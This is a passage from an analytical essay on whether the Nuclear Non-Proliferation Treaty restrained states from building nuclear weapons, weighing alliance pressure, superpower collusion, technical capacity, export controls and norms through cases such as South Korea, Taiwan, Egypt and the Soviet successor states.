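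Miller finds Gerzhoy's history convincing but asks why West Germany did not expect to be coerced. He answers that Washington had no firm reputation for opposing its allies' nuclear programmes until the 1970s. He also thinks Gerzhoy does not make clear what reassures an ally, since troops and consultation seem not to have been enough once the plan for a shared nuclear fleet was dropped.

If Gerzhoy is right, American pressure had largely settled the question of West German nuclear weapons before Brandt's government signed the NPT in November 1969. That supports the view that the treaty merely recorded restraint, but the record was still useful to other governments. The historian Leopoldo Nuti argues in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) that Germany was the Soviet Union's main nuclear concern all along. A private American assurance about West Germany would have reassured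 Moscow less than a public promise that inspectors could check.

### South Korea

In 1970 the United States told South Korea that it would withdraw about 20,000 of its roughly 63,000 troops there, and the withdrawal was complete by the following spring. President Park Chung-hee concluded that he could not rely on American protection. His government began secret work on nuclear weapons and looked abroad for a plant to separate plutonium.

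In April 1975 South Korea ratified the NPT and a French company contracted to supply the plant. By then American officials had concluded that Park was trying to build a bomb and could have one within ten years. In June he told an American newspaper columnist that South Korea would develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella.

The United States first held up financing for a South Korean power reactor. In December 1975 its ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked whether South Korea would risk its whole partnership with Washington for the French plant. South Korea gave up the plant in January 1976. In May, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld warned that the United States would review its entire relationship with South Korea if Seoul insisted on nuclear weapons. Park suspended the weapons programme that December.

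President Carter announced in 1977 that he would withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea, and the country again showed interest in French plutonium technology. Carter halted the withdrawal in July 1979. Three months later, President Park Chung-hee's intelligence chief assassinated him. Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, wanted American support and closed down what was left of the nuclear weapons programme.

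Park's interest in a bomb rose when American troops left, and he backed down when Washington threatened the alliance. The treaty did little to restrain him directly. It allowed the French plant as long as inspectors could monitor it, so the United States was demanding more than the treaty required. The treaty also didn't record existing restraint, because South Korea ratified it while trying to build a bomb.

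### Taiwan

China's 1964 nuclear test led Taiwan's military to draw up a plan for a reactor and a plutonium plant. In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada of the same type that produced the plutonium for India's first test. It ratified the NPT in January 1970. The next year it lost its UN seat to the government in Beijing, and soon afterward it lost its IAEA membership. Inspections continued under older agreements that involved the United States.

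In 1973, Washington persuaded West Germany not to sell Taiwan a plutonium separation plant. Taiwan then built small facilities of its own. In September 1976, after American protests, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that Taiwan would not separate plutonium. American officials doubted that the work had stopped, and in 1977 they demanded that Taiwan shut the reactor and dismantle its separation facilities. Taiwan, which depended on the United States for weapons and power-station fuel, complied. It restarted the reactor the next year under tighter conditions.

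The United States broke off diplomatic relations with Taiwan at the start of 1979, and their defence treaty ended a year later. In the 1980s Taiwan secretly resumed work on plutonium separation. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, had been informing the CIA, and in January 1988 he fled to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died within days. American officials quickly got his successor to agree to close the institute's reactor permanently.

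Taiwan is the stronger case for the sceptics. It broke its treaty promise twice, and the United States stopped it both times, the second time with help from a spy. The treaty's inspectors contributed to the suspicions of 1976, but they probably could not have ended either programme without American leverage.

### What comparisons of many allies find

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2014 statistical study by Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, found that states with security guarantees were less likely to proliferate. The same year, Dan Reiter compared kinds of commitment and found that hosting foreign nuclear weapons made a state less likely to seek its own.

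These results fit the idea that protection removes the motive for a bomb, but they also fit the idea that guarantees work through threats, since a protected ally has more to lose. Miller makes a related point when he praises Gerzhoy for going beyond Bleek and Lorber, who considered only reassurance. Selection could bias the estimates in either direction. The United States tends to protect countries in danger, which would make guarantees look weaker than they are, but it may also deny protection to governments that insist on a bomb, or withdraw it, which would make guarantees look stronger.

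Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018) gives less credit to coercion. It compares West Germany, Japan and South Korea and looks more briefly at five other countries. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka argues that American conventional forces near an ally are crucial to reassuring it, and that economic or technological dependence works better than coercion at halting a programme. His disagreement with Gerzhoy is partly about definitions, because Washington was using economic dependence to coerce South Korea when it delayed a reactor loan.

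Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, ask which threatened states can build a bomb at all. A state needs both a reason to build one and the opportunity to finish. A weak state with a powerful enemy has plenty of reason, but the enemy may attack first. In simple terms, the enemy will attack if:

loss it expects from the state's bomb > cost of a war to prevent it

A strong state can make that war too costly. A weaker one may find shelter behind an ally that discourages attack. If the ally also meets all its security needs, though, it has no reason to build. The most favourable position for a would-be nuclear power is therefore with an ally that offers some cover but not enough. The states to which the book devotes case studies fit this pattern well:

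| Relationship with a powerful state | Cases | Built a bomb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversary | Brazil, Soviet Union, Iraq, Iran | Soviet Union |
| Loose ally | Sweden, China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea, Taiwan, Pakistan | All but Sweden and Taiwan |
| Close ally | Japan, South Korea, West Germany, France | France |

Six of the eight loose allies built a bomb, compared with two of the other eight states. These are chosen cases, so the proportions are not estimates for all countries. The comparison also cannot separate the treaty's effect from the alliance's, because Sweden and Taiwan, the two loose allies that stopped, were both treaty members, while five of the six that built a bomb did so outside the treaty, two of them before it existed. Brazil, which Debs and Monteiro class as an adversary, may have lacked a motive. Its navy minister in the early 1980s said a bomb "would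 be stupid. We have no threats."

### Why two rivals would restrain their own friends

Protection and threats explain how a superpower could restrain its clients but not why it would want to, since a nuclear-armed ally can help deter an enemy. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union each restrained its own allies as part of a joint arrangement.

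Coe explains the reasoning in his contribution to Saunders and colleagues. If Washington let its friends have the bomb, Moscow would do the same for its own. Kennedy worried that Israel's reactor would prompt Egypt to ask the Soviet Union for help with nuclear weapons, and American officials later feared that a South Korean bomb would lead Moscow or Beijing to arm North Korea. Neither side would gain much militarily, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed them as much.

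The table illustrates this choice with invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the United States' yearly gain or loss, and the second is the Soviet Union's.

| | Soviet Union restrains its friends | Soviet Union lets them arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States restrains its friends | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| United States lets them arm | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

Both do better under mutual restraint than if everyone's friends arm. But each would like to arm its own friends while the other holds back. Restraint can last only if the other side would notice and respond. Suppose each government values next year at 90 per cent of this year, and that once it catches the other cheating it gives up restraint for good. If cheating goes unnoticed for T years, restraint still pays as long as:

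3 × 0.9^T ≥ 2

The condition holds if detection takes three years (2.19) but fails if it takes four (1.97). The sooner each superpower can see what the other's clients are doing, the easier the arrangement is to keep.

A treaty helps the superpowers carry out a bargain to restrain their clients. Each can check whether the other's clients have signed and accepted inspectors, and everyone can see a refusal. In this role, the treaty doesn't need to change a client's preferences. Clients join because their protectors press them to, and their membership reassures the rival superpower.

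Coe and Vaynman think the bargain also requires most states to comply willingly, because enforcing it would otherwise take too much effort. They think many states will comply only if someone stops the rest. Suppose 30 states could build a bomb, and 25 of them would give it up if the other five did. The superpowers would spend up to 10 units of effort to keep all 30 non-nuclear, and coercing each state takes one unit. They would not coerce all 30, but they would coerce five. The treaty helps them identify those five, because the willing states sign and the others hesitate. This screening is therefore part of how the treaty restrains states, although sceptics treat it as a sign that the treaty does nothing.

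Some evidence supports the model. President Johnson's advisory committee on proliferation, chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, concluded that the United States could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons without Soviet cooperation. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found support for their predictions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, but this depends on the model's account of what states would have done without the regime.

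The superpowers could also cooperate against proliferation in countries outside the treaty. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure stopped the preparations. But the superpowers did not always put nonproliferation first, and the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s. Nuti doubts that trouble with newly nuclear allies such as France brought the superpowers together. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike the United States, which made both want a stable Europe. If he is right, their restraint had a deeper cause than the treaty, though they may still have needed a treaty to organise it.

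### What happened when one superpower was left

The treaty kept gaining members after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when it might have lapsed if it was a tool of the two rival superpowers. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) reports that 28 states joined in the 1980s and 51 in the 1990s, including China and France.

They attribute this to American primacy. Once the United States had no equal, it had more reason to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which were the main way a weaker country could resist it. It also had more power to do so, because reluctant states could no longer turn to Moscow. The Argentine diplomat Julio Carasales attributed his country's accession partly to the "emergence of only one dominant power" and to strong American pressure.

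The treaty's original term ran out in 1995, and many members wanted to make an extension depend on nuclear disarmament. The United States wanted it to be permanent and unconditional. Its delegation, led by Vice President Al Gore, had 58 people, up from 25 in 1985. American officials had the conference moved from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats, and 174 countries attended, compared with 84 in 1990. The US Energy Department paid to fly in a representative from Palau. President Clinton sent firm messages to Egypt and to Mexico, which had just received a large American rescue package. The conference made the treaty permanent and adopted nonbinding disarmament promises.

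Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, who worked for the treaty's extension, called it "simplistic" to see the result as a massive power play. Many of the countries that joined in the 1990s were also newly independent and had no thought of building a bomb, so the jump in membership overstates how much restraint American pressure produced. Craig and colleagues also go too far when they write that no other state is known to have started a weapons programme since the Cold War, because Syria built its secret reactor in the 2000s.

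Their account is still a good answer to the objection about 1991, because one superpower with strong reasons to stop proliferation can use the treaty as two did. The effort Washington put into the 1995 conference is also hard to explain if its officials thought the treaty merely recorded which governments had no interest in a bomb, though they may have overrated it. Craig and Ruzicka's *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) quotes a later remark by the sceptic Richard Betts that the treaty is "a simple demand to the nuclear weapons have-nots to remain so." Such a demand can still change behaviour if a powerful state enforces it.

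### When pressure competes with the treaty and when it carries the treaty's effect

Superpower pressure is a *confounder* if it leads a state both to join the treaty and to give up the bomb, while membership itself changes nothing. It is a *channel* if the treaty makes pressure more likely or more effective, and that pressure leads the state to give up the bomb. Researchers should control for pressure if it is a confounder, but if it is a channel, controlling for it removes part of the effect they want to measure.

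Suppose that 10 per cent of states under superpower pressure pursue a bomb and 40 per cent of the others do. Take the channel first, and suppose the treaty raises the share of states under pressure from 20 to 60 per cent. Then the rate of pursuit is:

Without the treaty: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 40% = 34%

With the treaty: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 40% = 22%

The treaty has cut the pursuit of nuclear weapons by 12 percentage points. But a researcher who compares only states under the same pressure will find the same rate of pursuit with or without the treaty, 10 per cent at one level of pressure and 40 per cent at another, and conclude that the treaty had no effect.

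If pressure is a confounder instead, the selection effect makes members pursue the bomb less often than non-members, even though the treaty has no effect. Controlling for pressure again leaves no difference, this time correctly. The regression results are the same in both cases, so they don't show which one is true.

Fuhrmann, writing in Saunders and colleagues, calls the treaty both a cause and a consequence of American policy, so American pressure probably worked partly through the treaty and partly apart from it. Individual cases are a better guide to this than a statistical coefficient. Italy's partners used the treaty's terms to refuse its request for a waiver, which is evidence that pressure worked through the treaty. The treaty allowed South Korea's French plant, so the pressure against the plant is evidence of a separate influence. The same is largely true of Taiwan in 1988. This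 evidence suggests that the United States could stop a dependent ally's programme without much help from the treaty. The treaty's contribution is easier to see in the wider bargain, where it gave the superpowers a common rule for their friends and enemies.

### The allied debates of 2025 and 2026

American guarantees have recently become less certain while the treaty has stayed in force, which now allows a test of whether trust in the guarantees alone explains allies' restraint. If it does, some allies should start weapons programmes as that trust falls. Bell et al. (2023) had already argued that the foundations of American nonproliferation policy were in decline, and that Washington would have to "pay more" for future deals.

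By August 2026, according to Horovitz and Schneider, politicians in Poland, Finland, Sweden and Germany were considering whether their countries might need nuclear options independent of the United States and France. None of the four showed evidence of technical preparations for a weapon. Several European countries had instead joined a French initiative that includes nuclear consultations, joint exercises and plans to rotate French nuclear-capable aircraft through their bases, but does not give them shared control of the weapons. Public debate about nuclear weapons had intensified in South Korea and Japan, though both still relied on the American nuclear umbrella.

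No ally has abandoned nuclear restraint so far, but this is not yet a hard test. Allies see the American guarantee as weaker, but it has not disappeared, and the Trump administration has stressed that it still covers NATO. French protection may replace some of what the allies fear losing. Nuclear programmes also take time to appear, and Park's government signed for its plutonium plant four years after the American troops had left.

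The allies have stopped short of making weapons, as the treaty requires, while seeking foreign protection and building up civilian technology, which it allows. A cautious government might do the same without a treaty, because these steps are cheaper than making weapons and keep the United States on its side.

South Korea may become the most informative case. In 1975 the United States threatened the alliance over a South Korean plutonium plant, but it now allows South Korea to enrich uranium and separate plutonium for civilian use. If South Korea becomes able to build a bomb quickly, no longer trusts American protection and still does not build one, neither that protection nor technical difficulty will explain its restraint well. The treaty would then be a more plausible cause, along with South Korea's dependence on foreign trade and its domestic politics.

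## Technical difficulty and state capacity

South Korea has the industry to build a nuclear weapon, but many other countries may not. If most governments that wanted the bomb were unable to build one, the NPT deserves little credit for the bomb's slow spread.

### What makes a bomb hard to build

The main obstacle to building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, not designing the weapon. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium takes specialised plants and years of reliable work, and Hymans notes in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that specialists generally consider it the "hardest" step. Libya bought a complete enrichment plant and weapon blueprints from A. Q. Khan's network, but inspectors later found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

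A nuclear weapons project also strains the state that runs it, because it needs large numbers of scientists and technicians who will do painstaking, usually secret work for years. Hymans thinks keeping these people careful and motivated is harder than keeping the machines running.

### Why later programmes did worse

Many experts expected nuclear weapons to become easier to build. The economist Thomas Schelling predicted in 1976 that within ten or fifteen years even comparatively non-industrial countries could produce bombs without much trouble. Hymans checked that expectation against the experience of the 17 states that, by his count, definitely decided to build a nuclear explosive. He measured the time from that decision to the first successful test or, in rare cases, to usable weapons without a test.

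| Start of programme | Programmes | Succeeded by 2012 | Average time for those that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1970 | 7 | 7 | about 7 years |
| 1970 or later | 10 | 3 | about 17 years |

Chance alone would produce a gap in success rates this wide less than 1 per cent of the time. Hymans leaves out Nazi Germany and Sweden because he thinks they only explored the option. Counting both as early failures would narrow the gap by lowering the early success rate to seven in nine, still far above three in ten.

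The average times are much weaker evidence. The later average is based on three countries, South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29). South Africa was quicker than Britain or France, which took about six years. The average stays high with Jo and Gartzke's dates, but three numbers this far apart are a poor guide to how long a typical programme takes.

Hymans blames rulers for the decline. In states with strong professional institutions, leaders find it hard to overrule scientists on technical questions, so the scientists control their own work and stay committed to it. Where power depends on one man and his favourites, the leader can interfere at will, and he tends to interfere more the more he wants a bomb. Most of the early programmes were in states with strong institutions, and most of the later ones were in states under personal rule.

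Lack of money does not explain the failures well. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), finds that the states that built a bomb had lower average incomes per head when they started than the states that failed. Iraq spent about a billion dollars without getting a bomb, which Hymans attributes to the years Saddam Hussein's government spent bullying and dividing its scientists. But scholars disagree about how close Iraq came. Miller thinks it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 war ended the programme.

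China looks like a counterexample. It was poor and isolated, and Mao Zedong distrusted experts, yet it tested a bomb after nine years of work. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and valued skill over political loyalty when choosing people. Nie finished three years ahead of schedule. A slower project would still have been under way when the Cultural Revolution sent many of its leading scientists to work on farms.

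That history is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If bad institutions explain the failures and an exceptional manager explains a success under bad institutions, almost any result fits the theory. A better test would have raters judge each programme's management without knowing whether it had produced a bomb.

### Who was still trying

The slowdown in Hymans's data comes in 1970, the year the treaty entered into force. He argues that the treaty does not deserve the "lion's share" of the credit, because inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, whereas programmes had been failing since the 1970s.

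This is a good argument against crediting inspections, but it omits the effect the treaty may have had on which states tried to build weapons. Countries such as Sweden, Italy, Japan and West Germany had the institutions to run a weapons programme well, but by the 1970s none of them was seriously attempting one.

In a hypothetical group of twenty states, ten are well run and have a 90 per cent chance of building a bomb if they try, and ten are badly run and have a 30 per cent chance. If all twenty try, twelve succeed on average, a rate of 60 per cent. If nine of the well-run states lose interest, the average success rate among the remaining eleven falls to about 35 per cent, even though building a bomb has become no harder.

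The slowdown that Hymans describes could therefore be partly due to restraint among capable states. He would attribute that restraint to leaders who never wanted the bomb, while others would attribute it to alliances or the treaty. His figures cannot be used to test these explanations because they cover only governments that went ahead with weapons programs.

### Countries that could build a bomb and have not

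R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks the technical barrier has largely gone. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he examined the development of the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium, using the histories of twenty countries and declassified American and British government studies. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any material that exporters could control. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources".

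In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier to building nuclear weapons disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. If difficulty had kept the number of nuclear states low, more governments should have tried to build weapons as it declined. Instead, new weapons programmes became rarer from about 1980, which is a serious problem for that explanation.

Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp agrees that a state must know how to run a research programme, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states that did not. But he expects a lack of this knowledge to stop only a small number of future attempts, while Hymans expects it to slow or stop most of them. Kemp's evidence is stronger on whether a country can make a centrifuge than on whether it can operate a whole plant in secret for years. Several of the countries he studies, including Italy and Sweden,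 developed the technology but did not make weapons, so they never had to operate a plant in secret.

Easier engineering does not necessarily lead to more bombs if detection also improves. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) models the risk of proliferation as a balance between the two. Kemp is pessimistic about detection because a secret centrifuge plant is very hard to find.

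Counts of capable states also show that technical ability alone does not lead a state to build nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, found that 31 countries had some degree of nuclear latency between 1939 and 2012. According to a review by Lodgaard, Fuhrmann's later book counts 33, of which 13 could make only laboratory quantities of fissile material. The other 20 got past the hardest step, making enough for at least one bomb, but only ten of them built weapons.

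*Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?* (Fuhrmann 2026) names Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that can make fissile material today. Few, if any, foreign observers think these countries are running weapons programmes.

Kemp argues that most states able to build a bomb refrain because they value their ties to the United States and its partners more, particularly when they face no serious threat. He adds that many see forgoing nuclear weapons as part of being a responsible country, a commitment they formalized by joining the NPT.

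Some governments may stop short of building a bomb because the ability to build one is itself useful. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a chapter by Fuhrmann, describes how General Ivan Kukoč warned in March 1977 that Yugoslavia, then a treaty member, would build nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it. Because the NPT allows enrichment and plutonium separation under inspection, a member can keep some of the influence a bomb would give it. This makes the treaty easier to obey, and a capable state gives up less by obeying than it seems to.

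### What measures of capacity predict

To tell whether a state chose not to build a bomb or was unable to, researchers need to measure its capacity. Jo and Gartzke's scale counts how many of seven resources a country has, including uranium deposits, chemical engineers and enough electricity. Smith and Spaniel (2020) object in *Introducing ν-CLEAR* that such counts treat every item as equally informative and ignore errors in the data.

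They use a method from exam scoring, *item response theory*, in which some questions reveal more about a student than others. In a standard version, the chance that country i has resource j is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a_j × θ_i − b_j))

Here θ_i is the country's underlying nuclear proficiency, b_j reflects how hard the resource is to acquire, and a_j is how sharply it separates proficient countries from the rest. A rare, specialised ability is much better evidence of proficiency than generating plenty of electricity, which many countries do. The method also gives a margin of error for each estimate. The data set's documentation, *v_clear_df*, lists 8,086 country-years.

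Capacity helps predict which states try to build nuclear weapons. Jo and Gartzke found that states with more latent capability were more likely to have weapons programmes. In one of Miller's models, the odds of starting a programme in a given year are about seven times higher for states with a basic industrial base.

Even so, most capable states never start a nuclear weapons programme. If a state without an industrial base had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting one each year (a figure invented for illustration), the same state with an industrial base would have a chance of about 0.7 per cent, or roughly one in five over thirty years. Lack of capacity is a good explanation for why Bolivia has no bomb, but it cannot explain why about four in five industrial states would not start a programme in that time.

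### How suppliers made the work harder

The treaty and the controls around it also account for some of the difficulty of building a bomb. In 1978 the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries had formed after India's test, adopted the same condition in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much Western firms had sold to Iraq's weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, the group also began to control dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and later added a rule for items not on any control list.

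Article III already requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on all their facilities. A country could accept them without joining the treaty, but joining became the usual way to qualify for trade. Refusing safeguards would harm most countries with nuclear power. When Miller wrote in 2017, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the suppliers' group, as did all five main reactor exporters.

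Whether export controls also slow weapons programmes is less certain. Kemp argues that existing policies would not have stopped the centrifuge programmes he studied. But SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* finds that governments' diversion of peaceful imports to military use was prominent in the known cases of proliferation, which suggests that foreign supplies were at least a valuable short cut. Controls may therefore slow a programme without stopping it.

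They can also worsen the mismanagement that Hymans describes. He says Iraq came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers who exploited it. A government able to buy the same goods openly would have had a better choice of sellers. Secrecy also makes a programme less efficient, as Narang argues.

The 1992 controls came too late to explain why programmes were failing in the 1970s and 1980s. American pressure did more to hold them back in those years. During the 1970s the United States blocked planned sales of enrichment or plutonium separation technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan, or got stricter safeguards on them. Brazil and Pakistan were outside the treaty and the other three were members by the middle of the decade, so the United States was responding more to the technology than to treaty status.

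### Whether civilian nuclear aid spreads the bomb

The treaty can also make a bomb easier to build, because under Article IV members promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. Fuhrmann found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to pursue weapons. A government that has received training and equipment can expect a weapons programme to be easier, so it may be more tempted to start one if it later feels threatened. The correlation could also arise because governments that want a bomb seek out these agreements, and they may seek technical assistance from the IAEA for the same reason.

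Miller disputes the common belief that nuclear power programmes lead to weapons. He compared how often countries with and without power reactors started weapons programmes from 1954 to 2000.

| Definition of a nuclear power programme | Yearly chance without one | Yearly chance with one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A reactor in operation | 0.25% | 0.17% |
| A reactor in operation or under construction | 0.20% | 0.51% |

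The second row's rate of 0.51 per cent over 780 country-years reflects only four weapons programmes, so its apparent support for the common belief is weak. One of the four, Iran's, began while work on the country's reactor was suspended. After allowing for wealth and industrial capacity, Miller estimates that a power programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, but this effect is not statistically distinguishable from zero. He concedes that with so few cases his tests could miss a real effect.

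Among states that sought a bomb, those with a nuclear power programme were only slightly more likely to acquire one. Four of the nine states with a programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without.

Miller and Fuhrmann can both be right, because they measured different things. The agreements Fuhrmann studied cover research and training as well as power, and more than twenty countries signed nuclear power agreements without ever starting to build a power reactor. Those countries could gain skills without the two features of power programmes that Miller thinks restrain states. Power reactors attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which makes a secret weapons project easier to find. They also usually depend on imported fuel, so sanctions would do more damage.

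The treaty is partly responsible for both burdens, since it requires the inspections and helped set the terms of the fuel trade. Article IV may therefore have increased the number of countries able to build a bomb while giving many of them more to lose by trying.

Scientific exchange has had equally mixed results. A. Q. Khan learned about centrifuges while working for a European enrichment company and used the knowledge in Pakistan. Yugoslavia sent many young scientists to Western laboratories, but Hymans reports that thousands of its scientists and engineers left for good, including key members of Tito's original nuclear team. Two Yugoslav engineers went on to run the IAEA's safeguards department.

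Enrichment plants are a more direct concern than power stations because a country that builds one is much closer to being able to make a bomb than a country that buys its fuel abroad. The treaty allows such plants, and more countries may soon want their own. Russia has over 40 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, and the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering domestic enrichment as insurance against interruptions in supply (RSIS, 2026).

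## Norms, identity and domestic politics

A country that can make its own nuclear fuel still has to decide whether it wants a bomb. Sanctions, alliances and technical obstacles affect how hard or damaging it would be to get one. Some scholars argue that the NPT also changed what governments thought legitimate, so that they came to associate nuclear weapons with outlaw states rather than great powers. If these scholars are right, the treaty would have some effect even where nobody was ready to punish a violator.

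### Sagan's three models

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) sets out three explanations of why states build or forgo the bomb, and the treaty has a different role in each.

- In the *security model*, states build bombs to meet military threats. Each would like to be the only nuclear power in its region, but will abstain if its neighbours do. The treaty makes it easier to trust them.
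- In the *domestic politics model*, scientists, officers and politicians promote a bomb because it brings them budgets, prestige or votes. The treaty matters if it strengthens their opponents.
- In the *norms model*, a bomb is a symbol of what kind of state a country is. Sagan compares it to the national airlines that poor countries run because they think a modern state must have one. The treaty matters if it changes what the symbol means.

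Sagan's main evidence for the norms model is a contrast between France and Ukraine. France began secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the 1956 Suez crisis that many writers give as the reason for the French program. Charles de Gaulle later treated the bomb as proof that France was still a great power. Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet weapons in 1991 and gave them up. Sagan argues that, between the two cases, the treaty had replaced the prestige of joining the "nuclear club" with the prestige of joining the NPT.

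Sagan's contrast between France and Ukraine is weaker evidence than it appears. He lists seven other European states, including Italy, Norway and Switzerland, that faced much the same Soviet threat as France but did not build a bomb. Several had made little or no move towards one before the treaty existed, so the bomb's earlier prestige cannot have been very strong everywhere. Ukraine, unlike France, was also nearly bankrupt.

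Sagan thinks the nonproliferation norm needed the backing of powerful states, as well as argument, to spread. Opposition to slavery likewise became an international norm only when the British Navy began to patrol the Atlantic. When powerful states enforce a norm, it is hard to tell whether a government has accepted it or fears those states.

### Telling a norm from a penalty

In *Nonproliferation Norms*, Rublee (2009) uses social psychology to distinguish three ways other countries' views can lead a government to forgo nuclear weapons. Under *persuasion*, the government stops wanting them. Under *social conformity*, it still wants them but values other countries' approval more. Under *identification*, it follows the example of a country that matters to it.

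Persuasion, conformity and fear of punishment enter a government's calculation at different points. It seeks a bomb if:

V > P + R

V is the value a state puts on the bomb, P is the punishment it expects, such as sanctions, and R is the loss of standing it expects. Persuasion lowers V, social conformity depends on R, and fear depends on P. States that show restraint out of identification largely skip this calculation.

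| Reason for restraint | What would end it | What to look for in the records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fear of punishment | A belief that nobody will punish | Estimates of sanctions or lost aid |
| Social conformity | Other governments ceasing to disapprove | Worries about reputation |
| Identification | The admired country changing course | Appeals to that country's example |
| Persuasion | A real change of mind, or new leaders | Private arguments that a bomb is useless or wrong |

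Private records are much better evidence of a government's motives than speeches, because a government that fears sanctions has good reason to claim it is acting on principle. Even clear proof that a government was persuaded to forgo nuclear weapons would not be enough to credit the treaty, since the persuasion might have come from something else.

### Egypt

Egypt, one of Rublee's five cases, began looking for a nuclear option in 1960, when reports of Israel's reactor at Dimona became public and President Gamal Abdel Nasser threatened to match any Israeli bomb. Egyptian officials approached the Soviet Union and China, but neither supplied a weapon. The programme had closed by 1973. Egypt signed the NPT in July 1968 and ratified it in February 1981.

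Foreign refusals only partly explain the outcome, because Egypt had the money and scientists to do more on its own than it did. Nasser also had a rival in Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who controlled the army and could ignore Nasser's orders. Israel then defeated Egypt in 1967.

According to Potter, Rublee argues that the treaty changed what Egyptian and Japanese leaders thought a bomb was worth, and that it created commitments that officials' budgets and careers came to depend on. Solingen, who also studied both countries, thinks practical political and economic considerations usually came first.

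Egypt closed its programme before it ratified the treaty and before the United States passed its sanctions laws of the mid-1970s, so it had fairly little punishment to fear. This timing suggests that fear of punishment under the treaty was not the reason. It does not show that Egypt was persuaded either, since a lost war and a shortage of money would also have made a weapons programme less attractive.

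Egypt's ratification looks more like a trade. Egypt had long refused to ratify unless Israel joined, but it dropped that condition under Anwar Sadat, who had made peace with Israel and wanted Western power reactors. Egypt has since remained without nuclear weapons beside a nuclear-armed neighbour, which the security model does not predict. American aid and the peace with Israel could explain this restraint as well as a norm could.

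### The heirs of the Soviet arsenal

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet nuclear weapons on their soil. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, Budjeryn (2022) uses archives and interviews to reconstruct how each came to join the NPT.

| State | Strategic warheads on its soil | Status it claimed | Parliament voted to join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
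| Belarus | 81 | Non-nuclear | February 1993 |
| Kazakhstan | about 1,410 | "Temporary" nuclear state | December 1993 |
| Ukraine | about 1,840 | Non-nuclear in 1990, later "owner" of the weapons | November 1994 |

The numbers exaggerate what these states gave up, because the authority to launch the weapons stayed in Moscow.

Belarus needed no pressure to join the treaty. Its leaders did not want a bomb, and this had more to do with Chernobyl than with the treaty. The 1986 reactor accident had contaminated about a fifth of the country, and Stanislau Shushkevich, the speaker of its parliament, was a nuclear physicist who had entered politics through the campaign for the victims. The American negotiator James Goodby compared negotiating with Belarus to "kicking open an open door." Belarus asked for no compensation before it voted to join.

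Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbaev, tried to use the treaty's 1967 cut-off date to claim nuclear status, because the Soviet Union had been testing weapons in Kazakhstan since 1949. In January 1992 he told the French foreign minister that his country would of course join as a nuclear state. His foreign ministry argued that Kazakhstan was a rightful but temporary nuclear state. James Baker, the American secretary of state, replied that the treaty had no such category.

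Nazarbaev dropped his claim in May 1992. By then he had a defence treaty with Russia, and he was in Washington partly to sign an oil deal with Chevron. Potter (2022), in *Article Review 1142*, adds that Kazakhstan wanted a civilian nuclear industry and knew it would lose nuclear trade if it defied the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The NPT defined what Nazarbaev could claim, but his reasons for dropping the claim were largely material.

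Ukraine was the hardest case. In July 1990, while still a Soviet republic, it declared by a vote of 355 to four that it would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. Sagan reads the promise as mainly a way to assert independence from Moscow. Once Ukraine was independent and worried about Russia, its politicians became more cautious. They argued that Russia was not the Soviet Union's only heir and that Ukraine, as another heir, owned the weapons, but they did not claim that Ukraine was a nuclear-weapon state.

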